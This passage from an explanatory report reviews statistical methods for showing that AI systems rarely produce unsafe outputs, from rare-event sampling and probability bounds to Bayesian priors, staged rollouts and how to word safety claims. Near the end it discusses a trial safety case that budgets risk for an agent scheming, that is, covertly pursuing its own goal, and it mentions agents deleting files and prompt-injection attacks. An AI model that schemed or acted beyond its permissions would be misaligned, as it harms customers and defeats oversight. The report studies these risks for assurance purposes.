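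For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. A developer who will accept at most a 5% risk can't rely on an estimate that might be 16 times too low. No similar method is known for estimating the probability that a model gives instructions for a chemical weapon, which can take countless forms.

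Testers can also avoid altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished replies that look more likely to become unsafe. This resembles multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. If an event requires three stages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 10⁻⁹, but a tester can estimate each stage's probability from thousands of runs. Sampling from the original removes the risk of a badly altered model, but the tester still has to recognise which unfinished replies are more likely to become unsafe. If harmful replies start out looking like ordinary ones, the method will do little extra sampling of them.

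### Test where failures cluster

The methods so far study one prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies importance sampling to a whole set of prompts.

The inputs were school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. Failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, a low-effort version of GPT-OSS made 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. A search procedure starts with random problems, identifies which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes those more common in the next round. After ten rounds, the tester samples from the resulting mixture and reweights the results.

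The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The next largest was 17, and in several cases the method saved almost nothing. The savings depend on how the study defines a failure. It counts a problem as failed when the majority of several answers are wrong. The 156-fold saving came from votes of 16 answers, and with votes of four the saving on the same template was only 6%. Majority voting filters out occasional random mistakes, all of which must be counted to show that every interaction is safe.

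The lowest failure rate the study estimated was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Where no failures occurred, it gave an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, based on a million simulated votes. These votes reused answers from a stored pool, so they carry less information than a million votes with new answers would.

The search can learn only from failures it finds. Its largest setting runs ten rounds of 100,000 problems, which would have about a one in 20,000 chance of finding even one failure if the failure rate were one in 19.5 billion. A developer could start the search from known failures, but would then risk searching only near those. Correct reweighting also requires knowing how common each kind of input is, which is easy for maths templates but much harder for everything people might type into a chatbot.

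### Add up the probabilities of whole replies

A model's possible replies form a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. In principle, someone could judge every reply and add up the probabilities of the unsafe ones to get an exact elicitation probability without sampling.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for part of the tree and tracks how much probability remains. Suppose the safe replies found so far have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 0.1%. The other 2.9% could turn out either way, so the elicitation probability must lie between 0.1% and 3%. These bounds are certain rather than statistical, provided the check for unsafe replies is correct and always gives the same verdict on the same reply. The program always explores the most probable unfinished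 path next, and *BEAVER* proves that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to settle everything above a chosen probability.

They tested it on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, using five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling method did with the same budget.

Certifying a prompt as *safe* to the standard of the running example would be far harder. To show that an elicitation probability is below 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹, the program would have to find and approve replies with a combined probability of more than 1 − 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each of 40 steps, it would have 1.1 trillion possible replies, and the program could leave at most 56 unchecked. If the model nearly always gave a short refusal in the same wording, the program would have much less work to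 do, but it would still need to check the rare departures from that wording.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree for harmful replies, using the model's internal activations to decide where to look. The total probability of the harmful replies found is a guaranteed *lower* bound on the elicitation probability. The bound holds even if the search is poor, though it is then less useful.

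In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any reply that named one of three chemicals as harmful. After generating 1,000 tokens, their method's best lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was 5.95 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.00006%. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and gave upper bounds of 3.8% to 5.2%.

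A lower bound on the failure rate can refute a safety claim but can't support one. That prompt, for example, would use up a 5% risk budget on its own if people sent it about 86,000 times in a year. But for a similar request to Phi-4, some lower bounds were below 10⁻³⁰, which means only that the search had found very little so far.

### Prove most cases safe and sample the rest

Testers can ignore part of the input space if they can prove that nothing unsafe happens there. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof and sampling in this way for ordinary deterministic programs.

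In their worked example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, and small ones are much more common. An automated prover proves the program safe for all numbers below 50, which make up 99.43% of its inputs. The code that handles the remaining 0.57% is too complicated for the prover, so the tester samples only from those inputs. Each test is then about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, the combined method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

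If a developer has proved all but a fraction u of interactions safe, and n tests drawn from that fraction are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3u/n on the overall failure rate. The number of clean tests needed is therefore proportional to u. In the running example, a proof covering 99.43% of interactions would reduce the number of tests from 58.4 billion to about 330 million. To need only a million tests, the developer would have to prove all but about one in 58,000 interactions safe.

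The method covers all use, but it assumes that the tester knows how often each input occurs. If those frequencies change, the 99.43% figure is no longer valid, although the proof for numbers below 50 still is. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will answer a whole class of prompts safely, so its developer would have to prove something about the surrounding software instead.

### Predict when the first unsafe reply will come

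*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) is about how many times someone can send a model the same prompt before the first unsafe reply. If replies are independent and one in a million is unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes a million attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance of one within about the first 105,000. A lower bound of 105,000 would be correct 90% of the time.

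A tester who samples ten replies and finds them all safe knows only that the first unsafe one comes later. The method borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. A statistical model predicts how many safe replies each prompt will get before the first unsafe one. Testers then use a separate set of prompts to work out how much to lower these predictions so that they are correct at the stated rate. After that, the method can make a prediction for a new prompt without sampling any replies to it.

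The guarantee holds even if replies to the same prompt depend on one another. It assumes that new prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and that the tester decides how many replies to sample before seeing them. It holds only on average over prompts, so a 90% guarantee could be wrong for every prompt of one dangerous kind if that kind made up less than a tenth of the total.

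This could help a developer limit repeated attempts at risky prompts. It is far too imprecise for a claim about a billion interactions, which would need predictions that are wrong less than once in 19.5 billion. Because the margin of error in the method's theorem shrinks only with the square root of the number of calibration prompts, making it that small would take at least 8 × 10²¹ prompts.

### How close these methods come to one in 19.5 billion

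The running example permits an average failure rate of 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The table compares this with the lowest rates in each study.

| Method | Covers | Main assumptions | Lowest rate | Compared with 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model, Angell and colleagues | One prompt | Altered model fails as the original does; accurate judge | About 10⁻⁴ checked | 2 million times higher |
| Retrained model, Yang and colleagues | One prompt | Same, plus a signal that covers all failures | 10⁻⁹ checked, mostly single tokens | 20 times higher |
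| Clustered failures, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | A set of templated problems | Failures cluster and some appear early | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ estimated; upper bound 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 million and 100,000 times higher |
| Two-sided bounds, Wadhwa and colleagues | One prompt, or a sampled set | Known token probabilities; consistent check | Depends on how much of the tree is unexplored | All but 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ must be confirmed safe |
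| Lower bounds, Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Known token probabilities; correct check | No upper bound except from sampling, 3.8% at best | 740 million times higher |
| Partial proof, Ray and Thakkar | All use of a program | Deterministic program; known mix of inputs | 10⁻³ precision in the worked example | 20 million times higher |
| First unsafe reply, Davidov and colleagues | New prompts from one population, on average | Same population; sampling limits set in advance | 10⁻⁶, as an illustration only | 20,000 times higher |

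Some published estimates are below the permitted rate, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, but nobody has checked them against an independent value. Even if the Phi-4 estimate is correct, it applies to only one wording of one question.

Better measurements of individual prompts don't reduce the number of prompts a developer has to examine. Even if the developer knew that m randomly chosen prompts all had an elicitation probability of zero, up to 3/m of all prompts could still produce an unsafe reply every time. With no other evidence, the developer would again need about 58 billion prompts. The same limit applies when Wadhwa and colleagues extend their bounds from single prompts to a population, because they have to sample the prompts.

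Proof can reduce that number because it covers a whole class of interactions at once. Suppose the operating system provably denies permission to delete files in all but one in 10,000 of the 50 million agent runs in the earlier example. Only 5,000 runs could then delete a customer's files. If the developer allocates the whole 5% budget to this one harm, about 292,000 failure-free tests of runs that have this permission are enough.

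## Add prior evidence and widen deployment in stages

An engineer who proves that an operating system never lets an agent delete a customer's files may have misunderstood some part of that system. A careful assessor would therefore give the conclusion a probability below 100%. Let P₀ be the probability that a system cannot produce the unsafe event at all, in any interaction the claim covers. If the system can fail, let q be its unknown failure rate. The chance that all N interactions are safe is then

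P₀ + (1 − P₀) × [average of (1 − q)^N]

where the average is over the assessor's beliefs about q. The second term shrinks as N grows but the first does not, so the chance never falls below P₀. (The hidden-defect model described earlier had a P₀ of 97%.)

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor could show that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, or could be 90% sure that it has no faults. For a billion demands, the required failure rate would be 100,000 times lower, but the required confidence that the system has no faults would still be 90%.

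P₀ alone does not limit the harm if the system has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% probability of being free of catastrophic faults but would fail on 1% of flights if it had one. They doubt anyone would accept it without evidence that even a faulty version would seldom fail. A record of safe operation can provide some of that evidence.

### The worst case after a clean record

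Suppose the system has handled n interactions without an unsafe event, in tests or in real use. How much this should reassure an assessor depends on q, but few people could defend a full set of beliefs about q. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only P₀, then uses the beliefs about q that give the worst forecast.

Let x = (1 − q)^n, which is the chance that a system with failure rate q would have produced the same clean record. Let the future use be N = kn, so that k compares the future with the record. If interactions are independent at a given q, the calculation has three steps:

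1. The chance of a clean record is P₀ + (1 − P₀)x.
2. The chance of a clean record followed by at least one unsafe event in the next kn interactions is (1 − P₀)(x − x^(k+1)).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of an unsafe event, given the record:

(1 − P₀)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)x)

This formula puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P₀, on a single failure rate. Spreading it over several rates can't make the forecast worse. Suppose x is the chance that a faulty system has a clean record, and a single rate whose x equals the spread's average x replaces the spread. The overall chance of a clean record stays the same. The chance that a faulty system has both a clean record and a clean future changes from the average of x^(k+1) to (the average of x)^(k+1). The second is never larger, so the single rate never gives a better forecast than the spread.

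The risk is highest at an intermediate failure rate, because a system that failed half the time would almost certainly have spoiled the record, and one that failed once in a trillion interactions would probably not fail in the future either. With P₀ at 0.9 and k at 5, the formula is largest when x is about 0.69, a failure rate of about 0.37/n. The clean record then reduces the probability of a fault from 10% to 7.1%. A faulty system would have an 84% chance of failing during the next 5n interactions, so the overall risk is 6.0%. This agrees with the 94% chance of safe operation that Bishop and colleagues give for self-driving vehicles. They round this to 95% when they first describe the result, but a strict 5% limit allows future use of only 3.1 times the record.

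The probability of a fault could be higher than 7.1%, because a much lower q would leave it near 10%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that beliefs conservative for one forecast may not be conservative for another.

Beliefs that seem cautious can be far too optimistic. Suppose P₀ is 50% and the assessor treats all non-zero failure rates as equally likely. After 1,000 clean interactions, the assessor would put the chance of an unsafe event in the next 1,000 at only 0.05%, compared with 17% in the worst case. The estimate is so low because the assessor expects a faulty system to fail half the time on average, so a few clean results nearly rule out a fault.

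*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of failure rates. The paper compares it with the ignorance prior, under which 4,602 demands without a failure give about 99% confidence that the next 46 will also have none. An assessor who accepts only that prior's probabilities for three ranges (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000) needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the ignorance prior distributes probability within those ranges.

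### How strong the prior belief must be

Setting the worst-case risk equal to the risk budget δ and solving for P₀ gives

P₀/(1 − P₀) = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (k/(k + 1)) × ((1 − δ)/(k + 1))^(1/k)

This reproduces the values of P₀ that Bishop and colleagues tabulate, some of which appear here.

| Future use as a multiple of the record (k) | P₀ needed for a 10% risk | P₀ needed for a 5% risk | P₀ needed for a 1% risk |
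|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

As k grows, the last two factors in the formula approach 1, and the required P₀ approaches 1 − δ. A clean record of n interactions is weak evidence against a fault that causes, on average, one failure in 50n interactions, because a system with that fault has a 98% chance of producing the same record. Over the next 100n interactions, that system has an 86% chance of failing at least once. An assessor forecasting that far ahead must therefore have been almost as confident before seeing the record as afterwards.

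For the running example of a billion interactions and a 5% budget, the required clean record is about 4.9 billion interactions if P₀ is 50%, 1.2 billion if it is 80%, 320 million if it is 90%, and 47 million if it is 94%. At 95%, the developer needs no record. With the ignorance prior, the requirement was 19 billion. These reductions are large, but they depend on P₀, which someone has to judge. Two assessors whose judgments differ by ten percentage points could disagree by a factor of four about how much testing is necessary.

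### Widen the release as the record grows

The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which the chance of an unsafe event stays within the risk budget, given the record so far. It equals kn interactions in the notation above, so it grows in proportion to the clean record. A developer can therefore start with a small release and use each clean period to justify a larger release.

When a fleet expands, the horizon can shorten in calendar time even as it grows in interactions. Bishop and colleagues imagine a pilot in which five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k at 5, the horizon is 600 more vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon at or above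 15.4 months.

If a fleet grows linearly from zero, the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed, or 1.45 times when k is 5. Use of AI models has grown faster than that. If total use doubles at regular intervals, the horizon in calendar time stays at log₂(k + 1) doubling times, or about 2.6 when k is 5, however long the clean record becomes. At the 5.8-fold annual growth of ChatGPT's consumer messages in the year to June 2025, that would be about one year.

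Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that might delete customers' files. The operating system is supposed to prevent this, and an assessor is 90% sure that it always will. Before release, the developer completes a million test runs with no deletions. If each stage of deployment is three times as long as the clean record before it, the chance of any deletion during that stage is at most 4.9%.

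| Stage | Clean record at the start | Runs allowed in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 12 million |
| 3 | 16 million | 48 million |
| 4 | 64 million | 192 million |
| 5 | 256 million | 768 million |

After five clean stages, the agent has completed just over a billion runs in deployment. If each stage lasts a month and use then stays at 768 million runs a month, the horizon is four months and grows by three months with each further clean month.

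This schedule does not let the developer promise before release that all billion runs will be safe with 95% probability. The 4.9% risk for each stage applies only if the earlier stages were clean. Before stage 1, the record is only a million runs and the planned use is about a thousand times that, so the worst-case risk for the whole schedule is 9.9%. It can't exceed 10%, because the assessor is 90% sure that the agent can never delete a file. To promise a risk of at most 5% for the full billion runs, the developer would need the 320 million clean tests first.

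Widening deployment in stages still limits the damage from a fault. Suppose a faulty agent deletes files once in a million runs and the developer needs a day to notice and stop it. During that day, an average of about 26 additional customers would lose files at stage 5 traffic, compared with 0.1 at stage 1 traffic.

### When a model can always fail

A language model normally gives almost every possible reply some probability, so its rate of writing instructions for a chemical weapon is above zero. P₀ is therefore zero if we take the definition literally.

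Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "cannot fail" with "fails at a rate below some tiny limit". I call this limit q_S. P₀ then becomes the probability that the rate is below q_S. This change adds at most about N × q_S to the risk, which we can ignore while it is small compared with the risk budget.

If q_S is one in a trillion, the extra risk is 0.1% over a billion interactions and 1% over ten billion. Over 50 billion it is nearly 5%, enough to use up the whole budget even if P₀ were 100%. Consumer ChatGPT traffic at its June 2025 level would reach ten billion messages in about four days and 50 billion in 19. P₀ is no longer a permanent lower bound on the chance of avoiding every unsafe event. That chance can stay near P₀ for a while, but the lower bound eventually falls towards zero.

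Bishop and colleagues apply the same approximation to test cars. Their assessor is 80% sure that a car's accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, that rate adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk, which is small compared with the 10% they allow.

A limit of one in a trillion is hard to justify for a language model because it is about fifty times stricter than the required rate of one in 19.5 billion. An assessor who is 90% sure that the model meets this limit must already believe it is much safer than the claim requires, and ordinary testing can't justify that belief. A looser limit doesn't help, because under the worst-case rule a record without failures never supports a rate below q_S. Bishop and colleagues note that if q_S were one in a thousand, the method would still give a failure rate of one in a thousand after a billion demands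 without a failure.

### What could justify P₀

Formal proof is the most direct justification, but it cannot bring P₀ to 100%. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) treats proof as uncertain evidence because the proof-checking software and the specification can both be wrong. For example, an agent proven never to call the delete command may still be able to erase a file's contents by overwriting it with an empty file.

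An organisation's past work can also help. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments of this kind:

- The same team has built similar products in the same way, and those proved to be free of faults.
- The team's checks catch a known share of faults. If a design has ten faults on average before checking, and the checks catch 99% of them, 0.1 remain on average. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is about 90%.

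Both arguments have the same weakness. Years of use and inspection may reveal no faults in an old product, but nobody can be certain it had none. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test whether confidence gained from following standards leads to sound forecasts. The second argument is especially hard to make for AI models, because a trained network has no list of separate design faults for inspectors to count.

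Understanding a model's internals might justify P₀ without such a history, if it showed that the model had no way to produce the unsafe event. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, judge this understanding infeasible for machine learning, because training produces internal workings that are opaque to detailed analysis. They also call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They instead propose putting simpler, conventionally engineered systems around the model to guard it. Some guards need machine learning themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles, and so have the same problem.

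Systems with restricted functions are therefore the best candidates for a high P₀. Bishop and colleagues consider one plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not on a car on public roads, where dangerous situations are too complicated for a simple monitor to recognise. For similar reasons, a rule that denies an agent write access to customers' files is a better candidate than a filter that judges the meaning of text.

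Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple system is perfect than how rarely a complex one fails. An expert who has seen a simple design and some formal checks might reasonably conclude, "I think there is a chance that they got it completely right". No expert could conclude this about the five open-weight models that Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly.

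### Updates break the record

The forecast assumes that people will next use the same system that produced the record. A model update breaks that assumption, even if the developer believes the update made the model safer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much a self-driving car's safety record still counts after an update. Their assessor starts 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then releases a new version and wants to make the same claim about it.

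| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor has a strong prior belief about the old version's safety but knows the new one only by comparison. Discarding the old record and starting again would make sense only if the assessor had equally good prior evidence about the new version, though Zhao and colleagues note that an assessor might be tempted to do so.

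Frequent small updates can also use up a risk budget. Suppose a developer updates a model ten times a year, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes an unsafe event before the next one. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the year is 9.6%. A long clean record from before the updates does not reduce this chance, because the updates introduce new faults.

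If P₀ depends on a separate guard, it can remain valid after the model is updated. If no request can get past an access rule, that remains true whichever model sends the requests. The record transfers less well, because a more capable model may try requests that the old one never made, and some may reach a flaw that the old model could not have found.

### New users can make a clean record misleading

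Different users can have a similar effect even when nobody changes the system. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) describes a hypothetical fleet that drives 500 miles without an accident under five kinds of road conditions. The assessor expects the most dangerous kind to make up 10% of driving before the drive and about 23% afterwards. By Popov's figures, the forecast accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.45 per thousand miles, whereas a method that treats all miles alike would have lowered it.

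An AI developer who begins with trusted business customers and later opens the product to everyone could make the same mistake, because the first group may include nobody who wants a chemical weapon. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cautions that more observations do not correct for an unrepresentative group of users. Choosing early users at random from the people who will eventually have access would help, although attackers might still wait for the full release.

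*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* restricts its model to tasks where the system effectively resets between tasks, and excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next. A developer who adds permanent memory at stage 4 should therefore not count the runs from stages 1 to 3 as evidence about the new agent.

### Failures that nobody notices, and one that somebody does

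A clean record is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed an unsafe event. If the developer notices only a share T of unsafe events, n interactions without a known failure count as about Tn, as with a judge that misses harm. In the five-stage schedule, noticing only a quarter of unsafe events would raise the worst-case risk in each stage from 4.9% to 7.6%. If the developer would notice none of them, the record provides no evidence and the worst-case risk is the original 10%.

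A customer whose files disappear will probably complain, but someone who obtains instructions for a weapon has good reason not to. Even a deliberate search can miss failures, as Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests did. A developer can estimate T by planting examples, as in testing.

Once someone confirms an unsafe event, the probability that the system can never fail drops to zero. But *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) notes that the forecast for the next observation alone hardly changes. With the ignorance prior, one failure among a million interactions raises the predicted chance that the next interaction fails from about one in a million to two in a million.

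A failure affects the worst-case forecast for a long deployment much more severely. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has stated only P₀, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future safe operation to zero, and no amount of later failure-free use raises it again. An assessor who also has prior evidence that a faulty system would fail only rarely can regain some confidence.

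Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches engineering practice. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers withdraw it and repair the fault, or show that the design was not to blame or that the fault is rare enough to accept. A developer whose agent deletes one customer's files in stage 4 can't simply repeat the stage. After a repair, the agent needs a new P₀, and the assessor has good reason to set it below 90%, because the arguments for the first one also applied to a system that failed.

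## Write the claim or judge one already made

A developer who has chosen a risk budget and collected evidence still has to word the claim, and small differences in wording can greatly change the probability. A report could use "harm" to mean either that one particular interaction harms someone or that at least one interaction does so during the year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the usually low probability of the first event with the much higher probability of the second.

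### What to put in the claim

| Element | What the developer should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | An outcome that two reviewers would label the same way | The developer can decide afterwards that a failure didn't count |
| Unit | Reply, conversation or agent run, and where each one ends | Someone multiplies a rate per reply by a number of conversations |
| Deployment size and period | The largest N covered, with start and end dates | The total risk has no limit |
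| Users and adversaries | Who has access, and how many attempts attackers get | Readers apply a rate from ordinary use to attackers |
| Risk budget | The accepted chance of any unsafe event in the whole period | "Safe" could mean a 5% risk or a 50% risk |
| Confidence level | How sure the developer is of the failure rate, and by what method | Readers mistake an estimate for an upper limit |
| Dependence | Which interactions could fail together, and why | A change to a cache or a supplier invalidates the calculation unnoticed |
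| Evidence | Tests, failures, source of the queries, accuracy of the judge, prior beliefs | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
| What voids the claim | Changes to the system or its use, and any unsafe event | The claim outlives the system it describes |

The number of attempts matters even when the developer describes the attackers well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a security firm, of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, averaged over the scenarios. The chance would be higher for an attacker who could try 1,000 times.

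A confidence level also needs to be tied to either an upper or a lower bound. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that an assessor could use the upper confidence bound on a harm's probability to be cautious, or the lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation. After a test with no failures, the lower bound is zero however short the test was, so only the upper bound helps judge a claim that every interaction is safe.

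For the last row, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives a strict list of conditions. A reliability figure applies only to the software version tested, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. Any change restarts the test unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. For a language model, new standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters should all count as changes.

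### A defective claim and a better one

Suppose a developer makes this claim about the running example:

> Our assistant is safe. It produced no harmful output in a million tests, so we are 95% confident that none of next year's billion conversations will cause harm.

| Words | Defect |
|---|---|
| "safe", "harm" | No definition, so nobody can say what would refute the claim |
| "a million tests" | No source for the prompts, and perhaps only a thousand different ones |
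| "no harmful output" | No sign of who or what checked, or how much harm the check misses |
| "so" | Even a million independent tests support a 5% risk budget for only about 17,000 interactions |
| "95% confident that none" | Mixes up the confidence level and the risk budget |
| "conversations" | The tests may have been single replies |
| "next year's" | No mention of attackers or updates |

The word "so" is the worst of these. At 95% confidence, a million tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in 334,000, which would mean about 3,000 unsafe events in a billion interactions.

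A developer can make a better claim about the file-handling agent from the staged release, because an access rule is supposed to stop it from deleting files:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, release 4 of the agent will complete at most one billion runs for business customers. The probability that at least one of them permanently deletes a customer's file without permission is at most 5%. A run begins with a customer's instruction and ends when the agent stops work. The claim covers the agent's mistakes but not deliberate attacks. Before testing, our outside assessor was 90% sure that the access rule makes such deletions impossible. We then completed 330 million test runs without a deletion, each on a different task sampled from last year's use. The 5% is the worst case given that belief and the test record, so it already includes doubt about the failure rate. We assume that runs are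 independent at any given failure rate and that next year's tasks will resemble last year's. The claim lapses if we change the model, its tools or the access rule, if the agent exceeds one billion runs, or if anyone confirms a deletion.

The calculation requires about 320 million clean runs, and the extra ten million allow for a check that misses up to 3% of deletions. The 5% is a predictive probability, so it has no separate confidence level. A developer who relied on testing alone would have to state a confidence level, and at 95% would need 58.4 billion clean runs.

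This claim could still be false, and the assessor's 90% is a judgment. But readers who disagree can substitute their own number. Someone who is only 80% sure of the access rule would want 1.2 billion clean runs.

### Weaker claims

If the evidence can't support a claim of no failures, a developer can claim an upper limit on the failure rate instead. About three million tests without a failure support a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, however many people use the model. This kind of claim suits harms that are common, minor and roughly additive, such as rude replies or small factual mistakes, but it gives very little assurance about a harm that must never happen.

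Another option is to promise at most k unsafe events. If interactions are independent and p is small, the number of unsafe events follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ = Np, the chance of at most k events is

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!)

For k = 0 this is e^(−λ), the formula used so far. For k = 1 it is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which equals 95% when λ is 0.355. The table gives the results for a billion interactions and a 5% chance of breaking the promise.

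| Promise | Average number allowed (λ) | Permitted p if independent | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Permitted p under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 0.051 | One in 19.5 billion | 58.4 billion | One in 20 billion |
| At most 1 | 0.355 | One in 2.8 billion | 8.4 billion | One in 10 billion |
| At most 5 | 2.61 | One in 383 million | 1.1 billion | One in 3.3 billion |

Tolerating five events instead of none reduces the testing required by a factor of about 50. The last column shows how much of this reduction depends on failures being independent. The chance of more than k events is never greater than Np/(k + 1), because every deployment that exceeds the limit has at least k + 1 events. So without knowing how failures cluster, a developer who tolerates five events can accept a failure rate only six times as high as one who tolerates none. If a cache makes failures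 occur a thousand at a time, keeping to at most five is no easier than having none.

A cap of this kind suits harms that a company can count and compensate for, such as an agent buying the wrong item, but it makes little sense for harms such as a model giving out chemical-weapon instructions.

A claim for a shorter period needs less evidence because N is smaller. One day of the running example is about 2.7 million interactions, so a one-day claim would take 160 million clean tests. Short claims are useful for harms that the developer would notice quickly, since the record from one period can support the next claim. But daily risks add up, so the developer should also state the risk over all planned renewals.

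Narrowing the harm works best when a mechanical barrier blocks the narrower event. "The agent will never write to the backup store" is easier to support than "the agent will never lose data", and preventing those writes protects customers from the worst losses. Narrowing "dangerous chemistry" to a list of named chemicals is less helpful, since a user can ask about a dangerous chemical that isn't on the list.

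A developer can also promise to catch failures before they cause damage. Suppose an agent deletes a file without permission once in ten million runs, or five times on average in 50 million. If the unsafe event is a deletion that the company can't reverse, a 5% budget allows recovery to fail about 1% of the time. About 290 recovery drills without a failure would establish that at 95% confidence, provided that real deletions are no harder to reverse than the ones in the drills. An agent that deletes the backup along with the file would break that condition. This kind of claim suits reversible or slow harms, but not published instructions or stolen passwords, which nobody can take back.

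### A safety case with a target of one in 10,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

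They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This is a clear improvement on the Google DeepMind safety case they started from, which used the undefined term "severe harm". An earlier review had assumed the term meant more than $1 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for quantified risk tolerance because it specified nothing beyond "severe harm".

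RobotCorp's rules for updates are also good. The evidence for its code checks applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code until the new combination passes the checks.

The claim has no unit or deployment size, though. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 code changes in the three months. The probability that each one causes unacceptable harm must then be at most one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million tests without such harm. Testing is even less practical because the definition counts harm over the whole lifetime of the robots, so nobody could know within three months that a change was harmless.

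The safety case divides the 1 in 10,000 by cause:

- Human malice gets half, or 1 in 20,000.
- The agent's mistakes get a quarter, or 1 in 40,000.
- Scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal of its own, gets the other quarter.

Barrett and colleagues leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, so they develop the argument only for scheming, which gets a quarter of the budget. They divide scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through attacks on the company's own systems. They say they have not yet set these two allocations, but their claim about robot code already uses the full 1 in 40,000. That leaves nothing for attacks on the company, where they claim only that the risk is "acceptable".

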